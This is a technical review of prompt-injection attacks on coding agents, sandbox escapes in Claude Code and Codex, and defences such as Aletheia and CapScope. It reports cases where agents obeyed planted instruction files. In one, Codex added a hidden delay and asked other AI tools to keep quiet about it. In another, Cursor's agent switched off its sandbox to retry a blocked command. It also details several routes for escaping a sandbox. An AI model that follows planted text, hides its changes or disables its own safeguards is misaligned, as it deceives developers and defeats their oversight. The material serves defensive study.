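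Real attacks have succeeded much less often. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) replayed 43 attacks that attackers had hidden in text on GitHub, using five models and simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instruction, while a small, fast model did so about one time in five. These attacks probably fail more often because hidden text in a bug report looks suspicious, whereas a package name in a rule file looks like an ordinary project convention, and the harness has presented the rule file as something to follow. Removing hidden comments stopped all of the GitHub attacks, but it would not remove instructions written as plain sentences in AGENTS.md.

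The user's request matters too. *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) found that attacks on repositories succeeded most often, and agents warned the user least often, when the user asked them to run the tests. That request already calls for shell commands, so an extra one may attract less attention. Attack success rates in this comparison were highest for Codex, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that the request made little difference, with between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeding across five requests.

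### Where the planted text sits

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, studied in August how a repository's layout affects such attacks. They planted an instruction to run a script in 100 open-source projects, then asked an agent to explain each project. The agent was OpenCode, an open-source harness, running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They divided the success rate into two factors:

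success rate = R × C

R is the share of sessions in which the agent reads the planted text, and C is the share of those sessions in which it then runs the script. For AGENTS.md, R is 1 because OpenCode loads the file automatically. An attack through a README or a source file depends on the agent opening that file. Day and colleagues call AGENTS.md the most successful of the three places, though their detailed comparisons concern the other two.

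When the text was at the top of the README, attacks succeeded in 44.0% of sessions on the least modular projects, which keep most of their logic in a few files, and in 26.5% on the most modular ones. The agent opened the README about as often in both groups (92.1% and 86.0%), so most of the difference came from C, the success rate once the README was opened, which fell from 47.6% to 30.6%. For text in source files, folder depth mattered more. The success rate fell from 38% for text two folders deep to 8.5% for text four folders deep, mainly because the agent seldom reached files that deep.

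Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a defence, but their evidence does not fully support this. They compared different projects without restructuring any, so the programming language or type of project may explain part of the difference between projects. Their absolute rates vary between experiments. Text in the README succeeded in 25.7% of sessions in one experiment, but in another on the same ten projects, agents that read plain text near the top obeyed it 8% of the time. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

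In one such comparison, adding an AGENTS.md that forbade running scripts found in repository files cut the attack success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. This defence helps maintainers whose README an attacker has altered, but a malicious repository will not contain such a file. A developer could put the same rule in the personal AGENTS.md that OpenCode also loads, but the comparison did not include that setup, and a file in the project could contradict the rule.

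### A dependency that wrote an instruction file

Reading AGENTS.md before starting the agent does not help if another program changes it afterwards. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which Daniel Vaughan dates to 20 April 2026, describes a test in which a software library's code ran during a build, detected that it was in a Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md. The developer had asked Codex to change a greeting. Codex followed the new file instead, leaving the greeting unchanged and adding a five-minute delay to the program. In a comment, it asked other AI tools not to mention the delay. The pull request summary omitted it.

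Codex treated the file as instructions because of its name and location. Codex did not check whether the maintainers had committed that text, and any review before the build would have been too early to catch it. The agent had no internet access, but its work still left the isolated environment as a pull request.

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, and it is fair about access, because a library that can write AGENTS.md can usually edit the source code too. But the agent makes the attack easier to hide, because it can adapt the harmful change to whatever code it finds and describe the result as the work the developer asked for. OpenAI's argument also applies only to attackers who can already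 run code in the environment, and someone who adds an instruction file through a pull request has not yet run any.

NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions and restricting which files agents can write. It also suggests protecting AGENTS.md with separate security software, because the library in this attack wrote the file itself and a restriction on the agent's editing tools would not have stopped it. A harness could instead load its instructions from a reviewed commit before any build starts. The agent might still find the new file while working, but the harness could then present it as ordinary project content.

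### Setup steps that looked ordinary

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding AI vulnerabilities, attacked Claude Code with a project that contained no openly malicious instruction. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how they asked the agent to get the newly cloned project running. The project's notes listed normal installation steps. Its Python package would not work until it was initialised, and the error message gave the command for doing so. Claude Code ran the command, as many developers would, and this started a script that fetched a value from outside the repository and executed it. The attacker then had control of a shell under the developer's account.

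Claude Code decided what to run based on the project's notes and error message. Nobody examined the fetched value before it ran, and the attacker could replace it at any time without editing the repository.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports the researchers' claim that the repository contained no malicious code. The claim is a little generous, since a script that executes whatever an outside server returns should worry anyone who reads it. But the command looked like routine setup, so a developer would have had little reason to open the script. Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single demonstration and give no success rate. They also do not say which commands the user had allowed in advance. Claude Code would normally ask before running this one, but a user who saw only a request to initialise the project would probably have agreed.

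The researchers recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. Showing a script is fairly easy, but a fetched value can change after the user sees it and before it runs, so the harness would have to save the displayed value and run that copy.

### How Aletheia tests for unnecessary permissions

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposes permission-minimality testing, which checks whether a task needs the permissions that an instruction file requests. The system, also called Aletheia, removes one requested permission, runs the task again and checks whether the result still passes its tests. If it does, the task did not need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

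Aletheia needs an instruction file, a project, a task, a set of functional tests and a baseline. The baseline lists the permissions the task requires regardless of what the instruction file contains, such as permission to edit the source code. The tests and the baseline must not come from the instruction file, because an attacker could then define an upload as part of the task to make it look necessary.

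In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function from `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total` without changing its behaviour. The tests check that the new name works, the old one is gone, and empty, ordinary and discounted inputs still give the right totals. The instruction file adds an unrelated requirement that the agent first upload an archive to another machine.

A language model translates this demand into typed permissions, each pairing one kind of action with one resource. The upload needs three permissions: to read the archive, to run the file-transfer program and to connect to the other machine. Aletheia checks that each action suits its resource, so a permission to connect must name a network address, not a file. It also compares the permissions with the original text to find any that the model missed or invented.

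Aletheia then builds a sandbox with the baseline and all three permissions. Write B for the operations the baseline allows, P for the set of requested permissions, and access(p) for the operations that a permission p allows. The full configuration C allows

Allowed(C) = B ∪ ⋃ access(p), over every p in P

For each permission p, Aletheia also builds a restricted configuration C₋ₚ from the baseline and the other permissions. access(p) includes whatever the action depends on, such as the interpreter that runs a script. If another permission depends on the same interpreter, the interpreter stays available in C₋ₚ.

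The agent performs the task once in the full sandbox and once in each restricted one, starting each time from a fresh copy of the project. It always receives the complete instruction file, including the demand for the upload. In the sandbox without the network permission, the agent may try the upload, receive a refusal and carry on with the renaming. If Y is the project after the full run and Y₋ₚ the project after the restricted run, then

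p is unnecessary ⇔ Y passes the tests ∧ Y₋ₚ passes the tests ∧ Allowed(C₋ₚ) ⊊ Allowed(C)

Both versions of the renamed function pass, so Aletheia reports that the task did not need the network connection. It tests the other two permissions the same way, for a total of four runs, or n + 1 for a file that requests n permissions.

The last condition in the formula requires that removing a permission reduced the agent's access. If the instruction file also contained a request for permission to read the whole project folder, the agent could still read the archive after losing the specific permission for it, so a successful run would not show that the archive was unnecessary.

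Aletheia removes permissions one at a time, so it does not find the smallest set that would work. If a file requests two editing tools and either can do the renaming, Aletheia will mark each one as unnecessary, even though the agent needs one of them.

### Aletheia's results and their limits

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on the 314 attacks from AIShellJack and on 85 benign instruction files, 80 of which came from real GitHub repositories. Aletheia flagged all the attacks and three of the benign files, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The researchers measured time and cost only on the benign files, which averaged 44.35 seconds and US$0.22 each. A file that requests more permissions needs more runs.

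The perfect detection rate comes from a fairly easy test. Shi and colleagues used the renaming task for every file, with one model, GPT-5.5. Many of AIShellJack's payloads contain instructions unrelated to renaming a function, such as creating user accounts. The low false-positive rate is harder to explain. Real instruction files often tell agents to install packages or run style checks, neither of which is necessary for renaming, yet Aletheia flagged only three files. The baseline may already have covered such actions, or some full runs may have failed, leaving Aletheia unable to flag anything. The published totals are not detailed enough to distinguish these possibilities.

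Aletheia's results depend on the quality of the functional tests. If the tests leave out a legitimate requirement, such as publishing a build to a test server, Aletheia may flag a permission that the developer's work needs. If they fail for an unrelated reason, it may miss an unnecessary permission, because it flags one only if both runs pass. An attacker could exploit this with instructions that make the agent fail the task in the full sandbox. Teams that use the method should therefore read the file when the full run fails, rather than treat the failure as a clean result.

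Aletheia also cannot detect an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. The delay in NVIDIA's test required only permission to edit source code, which the baseline would already include, so removing a request for that permission would leave Allowed(C) unchanged. Aletheia would probably miss 0DIN's attack as well. The project may need the initialisation command to run, and the setup instructions do not mention the script's network connection, so there would be no request for network access to remove. The sandbox might block the connection during the test, but the developer could then run the same project outside the sandbox. Aletheia judges the instruction file but does not restrict later sessions, unlike CapScope, which fixes an agent's permissions before it reads the repository.

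An instruction file can also steer an agent towards insecure code, which again requires the agent only to edit files. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested this in October with files that presented defensive checks in C and C++ as bad practice. They gave 36 tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to OpenCode with two open-weight models, with and without the files. With the files, the share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from chance. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two versions was secure, and in 15 of those it was the version written without the file. Each agent did each task only once per condition, so a modest effect is still possible.

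The agents differed more in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the instruction file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause an error. The other two models mostly mentioned the file in their reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions an agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but the final message named it in only four of those. Even after recognising the attack, the agent wrote insecure code in three of the 18 sessions, each time for a task it had completed securely without the file. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore recommend running security tests on the agent's code, regardless of what the agent says about the instruction file in its final message.

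## Operating-system sandboxes around coding agents

Aletheia's tests end before the developer's session begins, while a sandbox works during the session. The operating system blocks a forbidden access when a process attempts it, regardless of what text influenced the model. Codex and Claude Code both have sandboxes, but each runs some of its parts outside them, and researchers found several flaws in those parts in 2026.

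### How the limits work

On Linux, both agents start commands through bubblewrap, which uses a kernel feature called namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system. Inside one, the project folder can be writable and the rest of the disk read-only, even though the user's account could write to both. A network namespace can have no connection to the real network.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described Codex as combining bubblewrap with seccomp, a kernel filter that refuses chosen system calls. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that Codex sets a kernel flag to stop the process from gaining new privileges. Codex had earlier restricted file access with Landlock, a different kernel mechanism, as *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes, and OpenAI moved to bubblewrap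 in version 0.115. Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, the local channels through which a command could get another program to act for it.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox framework, which restricts a process to the operations its profile permits. On either system, any program a command starts inherits the command's limits, as under Capsicum. But these sandboxes let a process read most of the disk by path, while a Capsicum process can use only what it already holds.

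| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| Where commands may write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, including temporary folders |
| What stays read-only there | Claude Code's own configuration, `.mcp.json`, `.vscode`, and the hooks and configuration inside `.git` | All of `.git`, plus `.codex` and `.agents` if they exist |
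| What commands may read | Nearly the whole computer | Most files, unless the user denies them |
| Network | Approved hosts, through a proxy | None |

Claude Code's defaults are weaker. The user has to turn the sandbox on, and if bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless it is configured to exit. Codex also has a sandbox on native Windows, where Claude Code has none.

Codex and Claude Code both protect `.git/config`, which GitLab warned a prompt-injected agent could alter. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so even an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of the folder that can start programs, so commits can run inside the sandbox.

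By default, neither Claude Code's sandbox nor Codex's stops a command from reading the developer's SSH keys. Anthropic noted in October that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to name each file and variable. Codex users can also block reads, although Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything regardless of configuration.

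Claude Code can also mask a credential by giving a command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when the command contacts an approved host. This gives an ordinary token some of the protection of a capability. Masking needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Credential files can be masked only on Linux and WSL2 (Linux inside Windows). On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead.

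The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each host a command tries to reach. It doesn't normally look inside encrypted connections, so if a user approves `github.com`, a command can send data to any repository there that will accept it, including an attacker's. The command also supplies the host name, and Anthropic warns that code may therefore be able to reach an unapproved host by disguising the request as one to an approved host.

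Codex avoids this problem while network access is off. A user who turns it on gets unrestricted access unless they also enable Codex's proxy. The proxy refuses host names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI calls the check best-effort, because a name can resolve to a different address after Codex has checked it.

File and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic, without network limits a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

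### One command, from proposal to refusal

The small web project from earlier has an allow rule for `npm test` and a deny rule for `.env`. In this example, a stranger has changed `package.json` so that the test script also tries to read `.env` and upload it. The developer uses Claude Code on Linux in Manual mode, in which the harness prompts for approval before risky actions, and has turned on the sandbox with automatic approval for sandboxed commands.

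1. The model proposes `npm test`. The harness compares this text with its rules, finds no deny rule against it, and starts the command in the sandbox without a prompt.
2. Bubblewrap gives the command a writable project folder and a network with no outside connection. npm then starts the altered script, which inherits both limits. The harness never examines the script's own command line.
3. The script tries to open `.env`. When Claude Code builds the sandbox, it includes the files named in deny rules, so the operating system refuses.
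4. The script tries to contact the stranger's server. Its only route is the proxy, which finds that the host is not on the approved list. Claude Code asks the developer, who says no, and the proxy refuses the connection.
5. The harness reports the failure and the refused host to the model, which may propose running the command again outside the sandbox.

In Manual mode, that last proposal normally brings up a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". But according to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule that matches a command also approves its unsandboxed retry, so the project's own rule for `npm test` skips this prompt. On the second run, the script has the developer's full authority and can read and upload the file.

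An allow rule can let a command run outside the sandbox without approval. This risk is easy to miss while the sandbox is on, because sandboxed commands need no approval. Strict sandbox mode prevents this by making Claude Code ignore any request to leave the sandbox.

If Codex ran the same command with default settings, the script could probably read `.env` but could not send it over the network. Codex would have to ask the user before running the command with network access.

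### Fewer prompts, on the vendor's own figures

Vendors also use sandboxes to let agents work without constant interruptions. The AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry reports that Anthropic's internal testing showed 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* claims the same benefit for Codex but gives no figure.

The 84% reduction in interruptions is the vendor's own figure. It does not measure how often users approved the prompts that disappeared, how many of those they should have refused, or whether they read the remaining ones more carefully. Users might read more carefully because a request to leave the sandbox is rarer and easier to judge than a request to run one more test. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish the operating system's boundary, which holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, from the rules about when to ask, which cause prompt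 fatigue.

Vendors have begun to use models to decide some of the remaining approval requests. Codex can route requests to a reviewer agent, which denies those it rates as critical and lets lower-risk ones proceed if policy allows. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model judges requests to leave the sandbox. Both arrangements further reduce interruptions, but the decision to cross an operating-system boundary then depends on a model's judgment of text that an attacker may have influenced.

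### Which parts run inside

Both sandboxes were built around shell commands, and their coverage differs most for the tools that edit files.

| Part of the product | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside, once the user turns the sandbox on, apart from excluded commands and approved retries | Inside, unless the user approves an exception |
| File-editing tools | Outside, under permission rules | Inside |
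| Hooks | Outside, with the user's full access | Probably outside |
| Local MCP servers | Outside, with the user's full access | Probably outside |
| Start-up probes, such as background Git calls | Outside in the GitSpawn cases | Outside in the GitSpawn case |
| Embedded previews and browsers | Outside, under the desktop application's own checks | Outside, under the application's own checks |

The two "probably" entries are inferences. OpenAI defines the sandbox as a limit on commands the model generates, but Codex itself starts hooks and MCP servers. A developer who trusts a project with a malicious MCP server should therefore not expect either agent's default sandbox to contain that server.

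Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or inside its separate sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to any program. Tools, hooks and servers then share one boundary. This boundary has to be looser than one around a single command because Claude Code needs its login and a connection to its model.

After the user trusts a folder, the project's settings can loosen Claude Code's sandbox by adding writable directories and listing commands to run outside it. Those commands still go through the normal permission rules, but if the project also supplies an allow rule for one, it runs with full access and no prompt. Anthropic blocks several of the most dangerous keys in project files, including the one that switches off file isolation and the one that lets sandboxed commands control other Mac applications.

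Until version 2.1.285, a project could also re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user had turned off in personal settings. The user's setting now takes precedence, but the project's other exceptions still apply. A developer can make Claude Code ignore those exceptions too by turning off retries on the command line, and an administrator can do the same in managed settings. They have to turn on the sandbox separately, along with the setting that stops Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

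Codex has both older sandbox settings and newer permission profiles, which can deny reads of particular files. OpenAI warns that if the older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any active configuration layer, Codex uses the older settings and ignores the profile. A trusted project's configuration seems to count as such a layer, so developers who rely on a profile to hide secrets should check which settings are in force after opening a project.

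### Sandboxed code that steers an unsandboxed tool

Claude Code's file tools run outside the sandbox but work on the same files as sandboxed commands. A sandboxed process can therefore affect things outside the sandbox by changing what an unsandboxed tool will do.

In an early example, the sandbox protected Claude Code's project settings file from changes only if the file existed when the session started. GitLab records that if the file was missing, sandboxed code could create it and add hooks, which ran with the user's full authority the next time Claude Code started. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) gives a severity of 7.7 and lists versions before 2.1.2 as affected. Cursor had made a similar mistake by protecting existing dotfiles but not new ones. OpenAI's description of Codex's protected folders also covers `.codex` only "when it exists", which leaves open what happens in a project without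 one.

According to NIST's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, a sandboxed process in Claude Code before version 2.1.64 could create a link inside the project to a folder outside it. When Claude Code later wrote to a path through that link, its unsandboxed process followed the link and changed a file that the sandboxed process could not have changed itself.

CVE-2026-88968 is a subtler version of the same fault. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026) reports that it affected macOS versions of Claude Code below 2.1.251. Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* appears to describe this flaw, without giving the CVE number. Jha's company, CodeAnt AI, reported it to Anthropic on 22 July 2026.

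In CodeAnt's scenario, a developer asks Claude Code to run a stranger's tests and fix any failure. The tests run in the sandbox, leave a helper process running there, and report a missing file. Claude Code tries to create the file with its Edit tool, which checks that the path is inside the project and then looks up the path again to write. Between these two steps, the helper replaces a parent folder with a link, so the tool writes the new content to a file outside the project even though the path's text hasn't changed.

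CodeAnt's controls make the result convincing. The sandbox blocked the helper when it tried to write directly to the outside file, and Claude Code refused a direct request to edit it. With the folder swapped, the Edit tool acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and replaced that file in three consecutive runs with no permission denials in the log.

The attack did not by itself run code outside the sandbox. In a further test, the overwritten file belonged to a neighbouring project whose development server automatically loaded and ran the change. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10.

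Checking the path again before writing would shorten the time in which it could be changed, but not eliminate it. Jha recommends opening each parent folder once, keeping it open, and doing every later step relative to those open folders. The tool would then write to the location it had checked, which is how descriptors work under Capsicum. If the file tools ran inside the sandbox, the operating system would refuse the misdirected write.

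Background Git calls can also lead to sandbox escapes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes how planted instructions could exploit Claude Code's handling of worktrees (extra working copies of a repository) to run code outside the Seatbelt sandbox. The attack combined links with Git's file-monitor setting. Claude Code version 2.1.163 fixed the vulnerability.

Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* mentions a researcher's complaint that Anthropic fixed two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox without properly informing users.

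### Previews and embedded browsers

The Cybernews report mainly describes SneakPeek, a flaw Noma Labs found in Claude Code Desktop. The application displays a project's HTML files in a preview pane. Noma hid a script in a file that looked like a test-coverage report. When a developer asked Claude to review or edit the file, the pane ran the script, which could read SSH keys and access tokens from the disk and send them out. No further permission prompt appeared.

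The pane had three protections: a policy against running scripts, separation of the page from other content, and a filter on the files it could request. The script policy did not apply to large files, which were handled by different code, and the researchers also got past the filter. Anthropic's first patch blocked direct reading of files, but Noma got around it with a web worker, a background script that a page can start. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it fully in version 1.30096.1.

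Forever Security's study, which Help Net Security covered in late October 2026, found related faults in the browsers built into five products. Vendors had relaxed ordinary browser rules so that agents could preview local projects or read open tabs.

| Product | What failed | State on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | No check kept a local page within the project folder | No fix |
| VS Code | The folder check covered a page but not its web workers | No fix |
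| Claude Desktop | The same gap as in VS Code | No longer open |
| Cursor | A web page could hide a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could choose the address that the browser displayed | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a link that the assistant offered could expose any file on the machine. A shell sandbox did not prevent this, because the browser never ran a shell command. Until fixes for Codex and VS Code arrive, Forever advises teams to search their trusted projects for HTML files that match the pattern in its technical report.

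Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user had trusted the folder, and OpenAI had not replied to the report it received on 27 July. Anthropic's refusal of the report Forever filed on 23 July is hard to reconcile with its acceptance of the one Noma filed a day later. If trusting a folder meant accepting anything its files could do, SneakPeek would not have been a vulnerability either. Ordinary browsers let people open a local page without giving it access to the rest of the disk, and a preview pane can reasonably meet the same standard.

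The Cursor case also shows that a working sandbox can fail to protect the developer if the agent can turn it off. Cursor's sandbox blocked the hidden command, but the agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The developer only had to press one key to approve the command. The attack's success depended on the model, and it did not work every time.

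### Disposable containers and virtual machines

A developer can avoid much of this by running the whole agent in an environment built for one task and deleted afterwards. A container has its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still escape to the host. In either one, hooks, MCP servers, Git calls and previews can reach only what the developer put there. The environment protects secrets mainly by not containing them, so it still helps if the agent's own sandbox fails.

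In Codex's cloud service, a set-up phase can use the network and configured secrets to install dependencies. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and keeps the agent offline unless the user enables network access. Install scripts still run while the secrets are present, so a malicious dependency could steal them.

Containers on a developer's machine usually contain more that can be stolen than those on build servers. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex login. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. The agent still needs a credential to reach its model, and a restricted key like the one for build servers is safer than the developer's usual login.

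A virtual machine can also lose its advantage because of what it shares with the host. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) describes SharedRoot, a flaw in another Anthropic product that runs its agent in a Linux virtual machine on the Mac. The user connected one folder, but the product attached the Mac's entire disk to the virtual machine with write access, visible only to the virtual machine's administrator. Researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to gain administrator access, then read and wrote files with the Mac user's authority.

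Anthropic closed the report as informative, without a fix. By the time of the July report, new versions ran the agent in the cloud by default, but people who ran it locally remained exposed. Fixing the kernel flaw would stop that one attack, but another like it would expose the disk again. Attaching only the chosen folder would limit what any such attack could reach.

If a container works directly on the host's project folder, a process inside can attack the host by changing files that an editor or development server outside the container will later run, as in CodeAnt's demonstration. Giving the container a separate copy of the folder is safer. The developer should then fetch the agent's commits from the copy with Git, since copying the whole folder back would also bring any settings planted in its `.git/config`.

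The agent's work still has to leave the environment to be useful. In NVIDIA's test, a pull request carried the harmful delay out of Codex's offline environment. A disposable environment does not prevent an agent from adding a backdoor, weakening a test or changing a build script. The developer has to read the changes, including those to configuration and dependencies, and can run the first build in a fresh environment that also lacks credentials. An agent with a token that can push to the repository can damage the shared project before that review, so the developer should keep the token outside the environment and push the changes themselves.

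## CapScope and permissions fixed before the repository is read

A sandbox has to allow everything a session needs. If a developer asks for a repair, the source folder stays writable throughout, even while the agent reads test output that a stranger may have influenced. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) propose dividing that authority among agents. Before the agent reads the contents of any file in the repository, CapScope, their system built at Peking University, sets an upper limit on what the task may do. It then gives each sub-agent only part of that authority.

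A sub-agent is a separate model session with its own context. The main agent, called the orchestrator, assigns it one part of the work, such as running the tests.

### Where the ceiling comes from

CapScope trusts the user's request, the user's private settings and the developer's system prompt. It treats all command output and everything from the repository, including project configuration files, as untrusted, so a repository file can never grant a permission.

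When a session starts, a language model receives the request and the names of the project's files and folders, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction, converts it into a set of permissions and freezes that set as the task's ceiling for the session.

The orchestrator gets its own permission set, which can be read-only even when the ceiling allows writing. It can then let a sub-agent edit a file that the orchestrator itself cannot edit. This is sensible because the orchestrator normally reads the README and the instruction files, which exposes it to much of the text a stranger might plant.

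A stranger also chooses the file names, so the prediction's input is not entirely trustworthy. Bouras and colleagues excluded attacks through file names from their experiment.

### Minting, deriving and invoking

In CapScope, a capability is a pair, written Cap[e, φ]. The effect e is Read, Write or Exec (running a command). The scope predicate φ is a test that takes the arguments of a tool call and returns true or false. A capability covers a call to tool t with arguments a when

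eff(t) = e ∧ φ(a)

where eff(t) is the kind of effect that the tool has. For Read and Write, φ checks whether a path lies within a given file or folder, after resolving links and `..`. For Exec, it checks whether a command begins with an approved program and arguments. CapScope splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run `pytest`, a Python testing tool, doesn't extend to another program chained after it. Kiro's older check compared only the start of the whole command.

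The harness stores each agent's capabilities outside the model's context, and three rules govern them.

Minting is the only way for new authority to enter a session. A trusted policy P takes the trusted input I and returns a set of capabilities, which the harness adds to the ceiling D:

D → D ∪ P(I)

D starts empty in every session, so permissions don't accumulate across tasks the way Claude Code's saved approvals do. If a task needs something outside the ceiling, the harness can ask the user to approve one more capability. The user's approval mints that capability, and the model cannot approve it itself.

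Derivation passes authority to a sub-agent. The orchestrator names a role, a subtask and the permissions it wants the sub-agent to have. The harness adds any that the role usually requires, then removes whatever falls outside the ceiling. If R is the completed request, the sub-agent's store Σ is

Σ = { c′ ∈ R : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D }

Here c′ ⪯ c means that both capabilities have the same effect and that c′ accepts no arguments that c would reject. Permission to write anywhere in `src/` can shrink to permission to write `src/parser.py`, but the reverse is impossible. If a sub-agent delegates further, its own store takes the place of D.

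Invocation is the check before each tool call. The harness runs the call only if the agent that made it holds a capability that covers it:

Cap[e, φ] ∈ Σ ∧ eff(t) = e ∧ φ(a)

Otherwise the harness blocks the call and reports the block to the model. It does not try to determine whether the call came from planted text. As long as every tool call passes through the capability check, every call that runs depends on a capability that traces back to a minting, however persuasive the text in the repository was.

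### A runner that reads poisoned output

In the paper's example, a developer asks for a fix for a login module's failing tests. The ceiling allows reading the project, writing in `src/`, and running `pytest` and a type checker. The orchestrator first starts a sub-agent called the runner, which may read the `tests/` folder and run `pytest`. It will later start another, the patcher, to edit the source.

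An attacker has contributed a test fixture (code that prepares a test) that prints an official-looking notice. According to the notice, the key for signing login tokens has changed, and a replacement key printed there should be put in a source file. The attacker knows the replacement key and can forge logins if anyone installs it.

The runner reads the notice and proposes the edit. A fixed list of dangerous actions does not stop the edit, because the target is an ordinary source file. A policy written for the task doesn't stop it either, because the repair requires writing in `src/` and a single policy for all agents has to give both the patcher and the runner that permission. Under CapScope, the runner has no Write capability, so the harness refuses the edit. The runner can still report the notice to the orchestrator, which might pass the edit on to the patcher, but no attack through test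 output succeeded in the experiment.

One weakness of the example is that the attacker's fixture is code that `pytest` runs, so it could change the source file directly without persuading a model. To prevent that, a sandbox would have to make the source folder read-only for the runner's tests. CapScope helps more against an attacker who controls only the text a test prints, for example through data from an outside service.

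### Three hundred repair runs

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope as an extension to Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. In May 2026 they tested it on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. One project had an off-by-one error in a date range, and another applied a discount in the wrong case.

For each project they wrote a hostile instruction for the agent to run a utility in the project or write to a project file. They planted it in the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The action could be legitimate in other maintenance work, but the repair did not require it. The action left a distinctive mark on disk, so they could check afterwards whether the attack had run.

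Every permission scheme was tested with the same four agents: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests. All four used the model qwen3.5-flash. Four schemes, five projects, five places for the text and three trials of each combination made 300 runs.

| Permission scheme | Attacks that ran | Successful repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
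| Fixed global policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Task-specific global policy | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy blocked familiar hazards, such as reading SSH keys or using `sudo`, but made almost no difference because the attacks needed none of them. The task-specific policy, like CapScope's ceiling, was based on the request and the project's structure and set before any agent read the planted text. So fixing permissions early reduced the successful attacks from 47 to 33, and most of the improvement came when CapScope also divided the permissions among the agents.

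CapScope did not make the model harder to fool. The model proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness allowed it in three.

Only two of the seven failed repairs under CapScope resulted from a ceiling that was too narrow. In both, the predicted permissions did not include writing the source file. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit but the workflow never passed it to the patcher. The remaining three ended with all tests passing but ran out of time, and the scoring rule counted them as failures. The tests were therefore passing at the end of 71 of the 75 CapScope runs.

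The slowdown is more noticeable. Five CapScope runs reached the 900-second limit and raised the mean, but even the median was 208 seconds. The model repeated a refused action in 27 of the 34 runs in which it had proposed the attack. The experiment had no developer to approve or refuse actions. If one had been present, the model might have stopped trying after the first refusal.

The test covered only five single-bug repairs with one model. A list of file names gives a fair idea of where to find a date calculation, but it is much less helpful for predicting what a dependency upgrade will affect. For upgrades, the permission ceiling would probably be too broad or too narrow more often.

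### Why the remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md

All three successful attacks against CapScope were among the 15 runs with text planted in AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues give two general explanations for successful attacks. A sub-agent may receive more permission than its subtask needs, such as write access to a whole folder when one file would do. Planted text may also influence the subtask that the orchestrator writes, so that the orchestrator requests the permission the attacker wants or the harness adds it. In either case, the action has to be within the ceiling, so derivation does not remove it.

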